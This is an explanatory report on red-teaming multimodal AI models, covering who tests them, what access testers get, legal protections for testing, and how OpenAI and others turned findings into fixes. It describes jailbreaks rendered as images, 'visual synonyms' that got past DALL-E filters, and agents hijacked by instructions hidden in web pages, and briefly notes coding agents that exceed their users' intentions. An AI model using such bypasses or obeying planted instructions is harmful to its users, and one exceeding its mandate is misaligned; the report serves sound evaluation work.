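# Red-Teaming Deployed Multimodal AI Models: Who Tests, How Findings Reach Developers, and What Systematic Evaluation Would Add

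## What is red-teaming of a multimodal model, and how does it differ from systematic evaluation?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video. One common type, the vision-language model, takes an image and a written question and replies in text. Others generate images from a description, hold spoken conversations or produce video.

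Red-teaming a multimodal model means searching for its failures as an adversary or a careless user would, with freedom to change approach. Systematic evaluation means measuring the model's behaviour on a defined set of cases with fixed scoring rules, so that others can repeat the measurement and compare results. A red team can show that a failure exists, but estimating how often it happens requires systematic evaluation. People often use the terms loosely and call any test of an AI model red-teaming.

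### The model, the product and the system

A test result applies only to what was tested. Scale AI, a company that researches AI testing, distinguishes models, products and systems. The model is the trained neural network. The product is the application that a company builds on it, with its own interface, instructions and tools. The system is the product in use, including its users and their surroundings, such as a university student working with an educational app. These terms aren't settled, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) uses "system" for a model plus its data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces, which is closer to what Scale AI calls a product.

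The difference matters in practice because much of the protection sits outside the model. A deployed model's safety stack is all the protections applied to it: training to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of use. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes an early example. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model or product and which protections it applied. GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, and OpenAI used software to extract written words from uploaded pictures, then scored those words with its text-moderation tools. Someone testing the bare model would not have encountered that filter and would probably have overstated the risk to users.

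The opposite error is also possible. A language model that seems harmless in a chat window may become hazardous once a product gives it a web browser or a way to make payments. Scale AI compares this to household cleaners that are safe until someone mixes them. For the same reason, OpenAI sometimes red-teams a new product even when the underlying model hasn't changed, according to its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024).

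### Where red-teaming comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue stood for Prussia and red for its opponent. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified computer systems.

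AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from cybersecurity. It reached a wider public in August 2023 at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the challenges, which included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and making it reveal a fake credit card number.

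The term "red-teaming" is less precise in AI than in cybersecurity, where it originated. A cybersecurity red team tries to get into a particular network, and people can usually agree on whether it succeeded. An AI red team typically tries to make a model produce something its developer has prohibited, and what counts as "breaking" the model depends on who is judging. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which draws on a workshop of researchers, officials and company staff, reports general agreement that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but also a dissenting view that it needn't involve an adversary.

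The dissent has some merit. Red teamers showed GPT-4V pictures of state flags and asked which state to move to, and the model favoured whichever flag came first. That failure could mislead an ordinary user who trusts the answer, even with no attacker involved.

People and programs can each do red-teaming or systematic evaluation. Ahmad and colleagues describe manual, automated and mixed red-teaming. A program that rewrites its request after every refusal is exploring much as a person would. A person who reads out a fixed list of questions and marks the answers on a checklist is doing something closer to systematic evaluation.

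### What a systematic evaluation needs

A systematic evaluation needs test items, each a single question or task, a written rule for scoring the answers, and a grader, the person or model that decides whether an output breaks the rules. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define in advance what they are measuring, state what they have left out, check automated graders against human judgement on a sample, and report the uncertainty of their results. The guide is mostly about measuring capabilities and explicitly excludes red-team testing as a different activity, but these steps seem just as necessary for measuring harm.

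Grading takes judgement, even when the rules are fairly simple. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, ran a pilot evaluation with rules such as not revealing the plot of a television series. Before NIST calibrated the answers, annotators had answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements (about 15%) on whether an application had broken its rules.

The pilot also put the same applications through both kinds of test, plus a trial by ordinary users. On a risk scale that runs up to 10, a meal-planning application scored 6.30 on a fixed list of prompts and 3.39 under red-teaming. A travel planner scored lower on the fixed prompts (0.72) than under red-teaming (2.88). The two tests thus gave rather different pictures of each application, though the lists were very short (eight prompts for meals, five for travel), so a few awkward prompts could have moved the scores a lot.

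The most common summary figure for adversarial tests is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced a prohibited result. Twelve successes in 200 attempts give a rate of 6%. Developers differ in what they count as an attempt, which makes published rates hard to compare.

A model can also achieve a low rate by refusing everything. Evaluators therefore need a separate count of over-refusals, which are refusals of requests that the developer's own rules allow. NIST treated withholding permitted information as a violation equal to releasing prohibited information, and told its red teamers to try to cause both.

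Coverage is the share of the relevant harms, input types, languages, users and product features that a test has examined. A vulnerability survey is a systematic evaluation designed for coverage. It lists a range of weaknesses, tests across that range, and shows which parts remain untested. A large benchmark isn't necessarily a survey, since ten thousand English items about one type of harm leave other harms and languages unexamined.

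*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) illustrates what designing for coverage involves. Its questions about pictures cover cases where the picture and question are both harmful, only the picture is harmful, only the question is harmful, or the two are harmful only in combination. It also includes requests to edit an innocent picture into a harmful one. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) separates harm carried by the picture from harm carried by the text, and does so across languages. Ten types of harm, five arrangements of picture and text, and ten languages already make 500 combinations to test, and varying the speaker's accent or the product feature in use would multiply that number.

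### What images, audio and video add

Some of the new weaknesses are old ones in a different format. A filter that checks only typed text will miss a prohibited request written in an image. OpenAI tested GPT-4V for this weakness in 2023 by turning a collection of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections) into screenshots. One of its responses was a filter that extracts text from images.

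Harm is harder to filter when it arises only from the combination of a picture and its text, because neither is harmful alone. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a picture of a machine printing banknotes, captioned "look like a million bucks". The picture is unremarkable and the caption is a compliment, but together they allude to counterfeiting. Their test pairs harmful items with harmless versions that keep the same picture but change the caption, so a model cannot score well by flagging everything.

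They scored models on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on harmful and harmless items. Guessing scores about 50. GPT-5.5 reached 81.1 when asked directly, while six openly available models scored between 45.9 and 67.3. The six models' explanations described the image and text adequately in at least 87.5% of cases, but identified why the combination was harmful in only 52 to 76%.

The same thing can happen with several pictures and no caption. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) uses sets of individually safe images, some of which become unsafe when viewed together. When each set was joined into one picture, moderation services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught between 10 and 30% of the unsafe sets. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 59 to 71%, but they also wrongly flagged around one safe set in ten. These figures measure recognition of harm,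 and a product might still refuse or comply for other reasons.

Photographs also let a user ask about people who never agreed to take part. A model may be able to name a stranger from their face or work out a location from a street scene. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and that it generally couldn't place a photo more precisely than the city. Such refusals have a drawback, as trials of Be My AI showed. The tool used GPT-4V to describe photos for blind and low-vision people, and its testers repeatedly asked what the people they met looked like, which a sighted person can see at a glance.

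Models that produce images, sound or video can also realistically depict a real person doing or saying something that never happened, even when no one asks for it. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers found GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model with spoken conversation, occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Video is harder to check than a still image because, as Scale AI points out, the harmful content may be spread over many frames or depend on the soundtrack. Spoken input varies in tone, accent, sarcasm, background noise and interruptions, so reading written attacks aloud with a synthetic voice leaves much untested.

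Some models act as agents, carrying out tasks by operating a browser or other software. An agent has to look at web pages, documents and images made by strangers, any of which may contain instructions meant for the agent. If it follows them, the user is the victim, whereas a user who coaxes a chatbot into saying something prohibited is the attacker. A refusal test built around users' requests won't detect an agent following a stranger's instructions.

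### An example: guessing a stranger's health

OpenAI uses "ungrounded inference" to mean a conclusion that neither the picture nor the text justifies. Among other things, it looked for guesses about people's health in a sample of GPT-4V's early traffic. In a hypothetical example, a developer's rules forbid its assistant to guess at the health of a person in a photo. A tester uploads a picture of a stranger on a park bench and asks what is wrong with him. The assistant declines. She rewords the question and tries other photos, and on the eleventh attempt the assistant names a disease. She records the photo, the question, the answer and the product version, and a grader confirms that the answer breaks the rule.

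That one case proves that the failure exists. If the developer believed that its assistant never makes such guesses, the case is enough to show that the belief was false.

One success in eleven attempts is an attack success rate of 9%, but it doesn't prove much about frequency because the attempts aren't a sample of anything. The tester changed each attempt based on the last and stopped when she succeeded. Someone else might have needed two attempts, or two hundred. It's also unclear whether the photo or the wording made the difference, or whether the assistant would give the same answer if she asked again. OpenAI said of its own practice in its 2024 response that red-teaming alone doesn't quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content. If she had spent a week on it and found nothing, the weakness might still have been there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research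 Priorities* (2026) lists missed vulnerabilities among the known drawbacks of red-teaming.

Now suppose the developer assembles 500 photos of people who vary in age, skin tone, clothing and setting, 100 of which show a wheelchair, a hospital bed or other medical equipment. It asks the same version of the product the same question about every photo, and graders apply one written rule to the answers. The assistant guesses at an illness for 35 photos, or 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 10% if the photos are a fair sample of those the developer cares about. Of the 35 guesses, 25 are about photos with medical equipment. The failure rate is therefore 25% for those photos and 2.5% for the other 400, so the developer has a good idea where to look first.

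If the count had been zero, the same reasoning would put the true rate for such photos below about 0.6% (the usual approximation is three divided by 500). That would be reassuring about this question and these photos, but it would not establish the rate for other wordings, other languages or spoken questions.

The developer would also want some questions that the rules allow, such as what the person is wearing. If the assistant refuses 30 out of 200 of these, the over-refusal rate is 15%. After a fix, the developer can run both sets again. If health guesses fall from 7% to 1% but refusals of permitted questions rise to 40%, the first set alone would make the fix look successful, even though a blind user can no longer find out what a visitor is wearing.

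None of this would have happened without the tester, since the developer had no particular reason to write 500 items about a failure it didn't know it had. OpenAI describes red-team findings as "seeds" for a fuller evaluation, which seems about right. But the 500 items all use the same wording for the question, and a tester who rewords it later may get an answer that the fixed test would never have produced.

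## Who tests deployed multimodal models, and what access do they get?

The tester in the park-bench example could have been an employee of the developer, an expert it hired for a month, or a journalist with an ordinary account. Her role would have affected which questions she asked, how much of the safety stack she could see, and whether the public heard about the failure.

Seven groups do most of this testing. The table gives their usual arrangements, though contracts vary.

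| Testers | Who chooses the questions | Who pays | When | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | Before and after release | Developer |
| Invited outside experts | Mostly the developer | Developer | Mostly before | Developer, and the experts if it agrees |
| Contracted testing firms | Developer, with the firm's advice | Developer | Mostly before | Developer, and the firm if it agrees |
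| Government institutes | Institute | Taxpayers | Before and after | Institute, within its agreement with the developer |
| Paid public competitions | Organiser and sponsors | Sponsors, partly through prizes | Before and after | Organiser |
| Academics | Researchers | Universities and research funders | Mostly after | Researchers |
| Advocacy groups and journalists | Themselves | Their own organisations | After | Themselves |

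### Testers the developer chooses

A company's own staff can test any version of a model as often as they like, and can see which layer of the safety stack stopped a request. Their main handicap is that they share the company's idea of what might go wrong. As CSET points out, a company planning a red-teaming exercise is predicting how its model will affect the world, and those predictions shape the choice of testers and the scenarios they try. The plan will probably miss any harm that nobody at the company has thought of.

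Outside experts can supply knowledge that a developer's staff lack, such as a language, a medical specialty or how fraudsters work, but the developer usually decides which harms they look for. OpenAI (2025) first tested GPT-4o's image generator internally and used the results to choose topics for outside testers, who came from Scale AI and from the Red Teaming Network, OpenAI's pool of vetted experts. This gave OpenAI most of the say over which harms to look for, though the testers could devise their own jailbreaks.

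Testing firms depend on developers for contracts, so they have some reason not to embarrass a client. They may also test products uninvited, because a striking discovery advertises their skill. Mindgard, a red-teaming firm whose founder is a professor at Lancaster University, reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) that it found a way around ChatGPT's image rules on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. In June the BBC covered another Mindgard test, according to bdnews24 (2026), in which GPT-5.4 produced gruesome and sometimes sexualised images in response to a prompt that didn't specify what they should show.

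### Testers who choose their own questions

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test leading models, often before release and by agreement with the developers. They choose what to test, but their remits lean towards national security, so they tend to focus on cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2025, the UK institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and the US centre looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. ChatGPT Agent is multimodal, since it works through what OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls a "remote visual browser environment". But testing whether an agent can be hijacked is quite different from testing how it responds to a photograph of a stranger.

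Public competitions, such as those run by the company Gray Swan, offer prizes to anyone who can make a model break specified rules. The organiser and its sponsors define success, and thousands of people may then try to achieve it. Competitions are good at producing many different attacks on a few chosen targets, but they are less likely to uncover harms that the rules don't reward.

Academics, advocacy groups and journalists can choose topics and publish results without anyone's permission. A developer would have been unlikely to commission the academic tests in the previous section, such as the one using sets of pictures that are unsafe only in combination, because they compared several companies' models and some performed badly. But independent testers have poorer access. They generally begin after release, when the public has already been exposed to any failure they find, and a company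 can close their accounts.

### Who tests images and voice in 2026?

OpenAI's 2026 system cards show rather different approaches to voice and images. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that listen and speak at the same time. Internal and external red teamers tested these models in several languages for risks including impersonation, identification of speakers, scams, emotional reliance and problems with child-like voices. They also tried distorting the audio. All of these except scams and emotional reliance would be difficult or impossible to test properly in writing.

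OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an automated evaluation that OpenAI ran itself, using its own prompts to elicit prohibited pictures. The only specialist it mentions is a bioweapons expert, who judged that in a limited number of cases, generated pictures such as infographics could help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a model released later that year, also relies on an automated evaluation. Neither card mentions an external red team, although OpenAI had used one for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025.

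The image models' cards therefore contain no evidence of outside testing, though outsiders may have tested the models, since a card needn't list everything. The GPT-Live and image cards don't mention the British or American government institutes either.

The system cards for OpenAI's general-purpose models put other risks ahead of those from images and speech. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* opens its list of the most important safety points with cybersecurity, then discusses agents that exceed their users' intentions while coding. A model's images and speech may not have had the same outside scrutiny as its hacking ability. All of this concerns one developer, and its practice may already have changed, since its *Deployment safety* page now lists cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1.

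### What each level of access reveals

Testers who use the public app get the same product as ordinary users, with every filter in place. They can show that a failure occurs in that product, but when an attempt to cause one doesn't work, they often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, because the two may look the same on screen. They also have to do much of the work by hand, and the developer may change the product during testing.

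A programming interface lets software send requests directly to a model. This makes it practical to repeat one request a thousand times, or to run a test like the 500-photo one in the previous section. But the interface may not have the same filters, instructions and tools as the app.

OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 show how much filters can hide from both kinds of tester. In the model's standard mode, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and its automated grader classified 685 of them (22%) as breaking the rules. The filters caught 658 of those and missed 27 (0.9% of all the images), which would have reached the user. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, only 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%) broke the rules, but the filters missed 58 (0.8% of all the images).

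The two modes would have looked almost equally safe to an outsider. OpenAI's own staff could see that the standard mode depends heavily on its filters, while the thinking mode produces fewer prohibited images before filtering. OpenAI argues that this isn't a weakness in the standard mode because the filters protect it, and that seems right for these prompts. But someone who bypassed the filters would probably get many more prohibited images from the standard mode than from the thinking mode.

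Testers who get early versions of a model can find problems while the developer can still retrain it. The red teamers for GPT-Live began with a version that had no safety training, which gave OpenAI a baseline, and then completed two more rounds as the safeguards improved. They worked without the filters and other protections used in the released product. CSET similarly recommends giving testers an unguarded version for comparison when the aim is to test a model's guardrails.

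Removing the protections also lets testers assess what a model could do if a safeguard didn't trigger, separately from whether it triggers. *Red-teaming*, an essay by a practitioner, makes this distinction. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may or may not be able to explain it correctly. If it can't, a jailbreak would be embarrassing but not very dangerous.

Testing early and unprotected versions also has a drawback, because nobody outside the company will ever use them. The released GPT-Live can interrupt its own answer, play a spoken safety message or end the conversation when it detects a problem. A red team working without those protections cannot learn whether they work.

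The deepest access is to a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model. A researcher can then run the model without an account, examine what happens inside it, and try retraining it to remove its refusals. The downloaded model also stays the same, so others can repeat the test years later. But a researcher with only the weights learns nothing about the filters a company adds to its own hosted product.

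No agreed standard specifies which of these levels an outside tester should get. According to *Red-teaming*, two exercises on the same model can differ completely in scope, access and time allowed, which makes it hard to compare them or build on another team's work. A claim that outsiders have tested a model therefore isn't very informative unless the developer says which version they tested, for how long, and with which protections switched on.

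### Legal risk and the safe-harbour proposal

Uninvited testers also often break the developer's terms of service. A researcher trying to get prohibited images out of a model looks much like a customer who wants the images. The company may close the researcher's account and could in principle sue.

*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for people who do research in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. The legal protection is a company's promise not to sue them for this research, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

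One objection is that a malicious user can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vouching is easier to police, but it favours people with institutional backing. Anyone can appeal, but only after a suspension has interrupted their work. Longpre and colleagues were also wary of relying on companies' own researcher programmes, where the company being tested picks the testers.

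Developers have adopted parts of this. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, after seeing an early draft, extended its existing promise to security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if researchers disclosed their findings properly. Both policies were somewhat unclear about which activities they covered. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a later Stanford HAI policy brief, criticized company policies for not letting researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security.

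The brief contrasts this with software security, where researchers have voluntary commitments from companies, established norms for reporting flaws and US Justice Department protections. AI researchers have had one modest success in US copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and some feared it might apply to jailbreaks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office clarified that common research techniques don't violate the section. This removes one legal threat, but companies can still close researchers' accounts.

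Even if a company promises not to sue a tester, a prosecutor could still charge her.

### Testing for sexual images of children

That limit matters most for sexual images of children. A tester can produce, record and delete an example of most prohibited material, but may commit a serious crime as soon as a model generates one of these images. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that making, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in the UK even if a model generated them.

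Developers have often been unable to test directly whether their models can produce child sexual abuse images. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law either prevented companies from doing this testing or put them at significant legal risk. The same applied to extreme pornography and to intimate images of adults made without their consent. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

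Companies therefore test with lawful substitutes. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, recommends that specialists in child safety and law help choose which risks to test directly and which to approach through related scenarios. A test may still produce an illegal image by accident. Companies in the US must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and the coalition has written a template they can use to tell investigators that the image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual kind.

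The Tech Coalition concedes that these constraints limit what testing can reveal. A model might handle every lawful substitute correctly and still fail on illegal material, and nobody could measure the difference without breaking the law. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (July 2026) reports that researchers have developed a way to audit models for harmful capabilities without generating anything or prompting for illegal output. This could be especially useful for openly available models, which offenders can adapt. Testers would still need to check separately whether a particular product's filters would block a request.

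In the UK, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence covers people investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or testing whether the technology could be used that way. The offences it applies to include those on sexual images of children, extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and make it an offence to break the conditions.

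But section 111 makes testing lawful only once Parliament has approved the regulations and ministers have then authorised particular testers. Until then, a developer that deliberately generates such an image faces the same criminal law as before. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The section would not protect an academic or journalist without authorisation. It also permits testing but doesn't require it, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported in November 2025 that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

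US law has moved faster to restrict AI-generated abuse images than to protect testing for them. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites a count of 45 states with laws on AI-generated or computer-edited abuse images by August 2025. OpenAI asks states to protect good-faith red-teaming, and asks federal policymakers for clear protections for red-teaming with images, in cooperation with the Justice Department. The company was evidently not convinced in April 2026 that such protections existed.

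The same document recommends that states clarify that attempting to create an abuse image is a crime, even if a safeguard blocks the attempt. That would help prosecutors deal with people who repeatedly probe a model for weaknesses. It would also make a legal exception for testers more necessary, since red teams also probe models repeatedly.

Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn called for a federal safe harbour in a *New York Times* article after xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people. According to Newser's summary, she compared the situation to cybersecurity, where the Justice Department protected good-faith researchers only in 2022, after major attacks by Russian hackers. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about the article, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is very interested in making its model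 safer. A safe harbour won't achieve much at a company that doesn't want to test, because it only removes a reason not to test.

Two bills in Congress address related problems, but neither would clearly protect someone who tries to make a finished model produce an illegal image. The first, described on BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) page, would protect cloud companies that store child sexual abuse material for the police. It moved from one chamber to the other in May 2026. The second, from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, concerns removing such material from the data used to train models. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reports that the bill would protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith.

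Under the British approach, named organisations know in advance that they are authorised to test, and the government can control how they handle the material. The American proposals would protect anyone acting in good faith, which could cover more people, but testers would have to show afterwards that their motives were good. For material this harmful, advance authorisation seems safer, provided ministers grant it quickly enough to keep up with new models.

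### Pay, disturbing material and confidentiality

Developers publish little about the people who do this work. When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it promised to pay them for their projects and warned that many projects involved non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's 2026 cards for GPT-Live, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't mention pay, hours or psychological support. Pixel Envy asserts in passing that the industry often outsources what it calls red-teaming to contractors in developing countries, but gives no figures.

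Image testing is likely to be harder on people than text testing, because a successful attack puts the prohibited picture on the tester's screen. Automated grading can reduce how much of this they see. For Images 2.0, a model judged each picture ten times and OpenAI used the consensus, so nobody necessarily had to look at all 685 violations. But OpenAI warns in the Images 2.5 card that automated labels may contain errors, so someone still has to check a sample.

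Information about languages and regions is also patchy. OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the model's more than 100 outside testers spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. The GPT-Live card mentions testing "across languages" without listing them. Even a long list would not show how thoroughly each language was tested, since one person may have been the only speaker of several. CSET warns more generally that testers may not resemble the ordinary users or skilled attackers whose behaviour they are supposed to represent.

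There are good reasons to keep findings confidential, since a published attack can help other attackers, but confidentiality also slows testers down. *Red-teaming* describes a field in which most people learn on the job and discuss their findings only with those who need to know. Some are probably working on problems that a tester at another company has already solved.

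## How does a developer turn a red-teaming discovery into a mitigation?

A mitigation is a change to a model, its filters, the product or its rules that makes a known failure rarer or less harmful. A red teamer's discovery rarely includes one. When the assistant in the park-bench example names a disease, the developer has a photo, a question and a bad answer, but still has to decide whether the answer breaks a rule, find out how often this happens, choose which part of the product to change, and check that the change hasn't made something else worse.

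Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI turned red-teaming findings into mitigations in 2024. Much of what happens to a finding depends on choices the company makes before testing starts.

### From a list of worries to a labelled finding

OpenAI begins with a threat model, which describes what could go wrong, who might be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. Its own staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities are new. OpenAI then uses the threat model to decide which red-teamers to recruit. For GPT-4, it prioritized expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, experience with misinformation and bias in images mattered more.

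Testers receive a particular version of the model, a set of instructions and an interface, all of which affect what they find. Open-ended instructions suit a search for unknown risks, while instructions for testing known risks may specify the topics and the type of attacker. A copy of the consumer app leads testers to use the model as customers would. A data-labelling interface produces tidier records but leaves less room to explore. Findings about an early version may no longer apply once OpenAI retrains the model.

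OpenAI asks each tester to record the prompt and the output (or the whole conversation), the type of harm, a risk level, and how they chose that level. In the park-bench case, the record might include the photo, the question, the disease the model named, the label "guessing at health", a rating of "medium", and a note that the failure took eleven attempts to produce. Ahmad and colleagues expect these records to become more elaborate as conversations get longer and involve more kinds of data. For example, a transcript of a spoken conversation omits the tone of voice that may have caused the failure.

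Risk levels are partly a matter of opinion. Microsoft's AI red team has tested more than 100 of the company's products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues argue that a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it. A scale that rates only the output would score both cases the same.

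Next, someone at the company compares the finding with its rules. If an existing rule covers the behaviour, they decide whether the output broke it. If no rule applies, they can write one, or change how they want the model to behave without calling the old behaviour a violation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The company makes the decision, so it can drop a finding at this stage even if everyone agrees that the behaviour occurred.

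### From one failure to a repeatable test

DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, is one of the better-documented examples of what a developer does after red-teaming finds a problem. Open-ended red-teaming had exposed gaps in the model's protections against misleading images, sexual images and images of self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a larger set of prompts based on the testers' own. In ChatGPT, a language model turned each user's request into the final prompt for the image generator. OpenAI used GPT-4 to check whether this language model had either refused each bad prompt or rewritten it enough to make it acceptable.

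This gave OpenAI a test it could easily rerun after every change. But the grader judged the text of requests, not the pictures, so an innocent-sounding request that led to a prohibited picture could have passed. Red teamers had already used what OpenAI calls "visual synonyms" to get past DALL-E's defences against sexual images, and OpenAI had strengthened those defences before release.

Generating more prompts from a seed adds new wordings and settings, but the new prompts are likely to reflect the original tester's idea of how the model might fail.

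Some failures can be discovered only by measuring many outputs, so discovery and measurement happen together. To test whether an image generator stereotyped people by gender, Microsoft's team wrote prompts for office scenes that didn't specify anyone's gender. A single picture of a male boss with a female secretary would not have proved stereotyping, so the team generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people by hand.

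### Where the fix can go

After measuring the problem, the developer can retrain the model, adjust a filter, change the instructions the product gives the model, redesign the product, or tell people not to use it for certain purposes. Google (2026) reports using most of these. It trains its models further to follow its content rules, then adds safety filters and "conditional system instructions" outside the model.

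Instructions are usually the quickest to change. When Anthropic tested its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found weaknesses in some areas of child safety. It dealt with most of them by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions that its claude.ai app gives the model, and is working on changes to training for future releases. In later tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations, which suggests that this kind of fix can help. But a company that builds its own app on a Claude model writes its own instructions, so its users won't necessarily benefit.

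Retraining protects every product that uses the model, but it takes longer and can cause unintended changes in behaviour, so developers test again afterwards.

### GPT-4V in 2023: refusing to guess about people

To prepare GPT-4V, OpenAI worked with more than a thousand early users over three months, as well as outside experts. It analysed a sample of the early users' prompts from July and August 2023. In a fifth of them, users asked for a general explanation or description of an image. Looking more closely, OpenAI found requests for diagnoses and medication advice, along with several kinds of privacy problem.

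The experts concentrated on what images added to GPT-4. OpenAI reported on six areas in which it found their feedback especially useful:

- scientific proficiency
- medical advice
- stereotyping and ungrounded inferences
- disinformation
- hateful content
- visual vulnerabilities, such as the model's preference for whichever state flag came first

Ungrounded inferences are the clearest example of a discovery leading to a fix. When testers made an early version choose between options and then explain its choice, the explanation often contained stereotypes. When they asked it to advise a woman in a picture, it talked about body weight. OpenAI had people review the examples from the red-teaming campaign, then added them to the training data with a refusal as the desired answer. After this training, the model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's internal tests.

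That is a strong result, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the test questions separate from the training examples, and it doesn't report how often the model refused harmless questions about people. It called the approach "conservative" and hoped to let the model answer more questions about people later. OpenAI also wanted refusals to be short and direct, and training raised the share that met this standard from 7.5% to 50%.

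Findings in the other areas mostly led to weaker responses. Medically trained testers found that the model could interpret the same scan correctly one time and wrongly the next, and they warned about confusion between a patient's left and right sides. OpenAI responded by declaring the model unfit for any medical function. For hateful content, it added refusals for some but not all of the obviously harmful cases, and the model still missed the modern meaning of some symbols. OpenAI left problems like the flag order for future versions.

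This is partly because the findings differed in kind. A developer can train a model to refuse questions it should never answer. But a model that reads scans unreliably lacks an ability, and training it to refuse helps only if the developer is willing to give up its correct readings too.

### Be My Eyes and the cost of a refusal

The refusals also affected people who had a good reason to ask about strangers' faces. Be My Eyes began piloting its photo-description tool, Be My AI, in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

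Some problems that testers reported had fairly conventional remedies. One tester said the tool had "very confidently" described a menu item that wasn't there. OpenAI reduced the number and severity of such errors during the trial, and Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street. Be My Eyes also let users switch to a human volunteer, a safeguard that required no change to the model.

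The dispute over faces was harder because the testers were objecting to a protection. They wanted the tool to describe people they met, people in social media posts, and pictures of themselves. OpenAI was worried about privacy, the laws on analysing faces, and biased descriptions.

OpenAI settled on letting the Be My Eyes tool describe people's faces and other features without identifying them by name, and in September 2023 it was designing protections to do this. The company hoped to let blind users identify people eventually, and it openly asked whether the rules should give those users special consideration.

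This seems a sensible compromise, since most of the privacy risk comes from learning who a stranger is. A developer might reasonably permit descriptions in one app and restrict them in another, because a description that helps a blind person at a party could help someone else search for a particular stranger. A red team could have shown that GPT-4V was able to describe faces, but that wouldn't have settled who should be allowed to ask for a description.

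### GPT-4o in 2024: four phases of testing

OpenAI ran its outside testing of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. More than 100 testers worked in four phases, and OpenAI gave them more of the model's abilities to test as it developed its safeguards.

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | What they could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio and text, in single exchanges |
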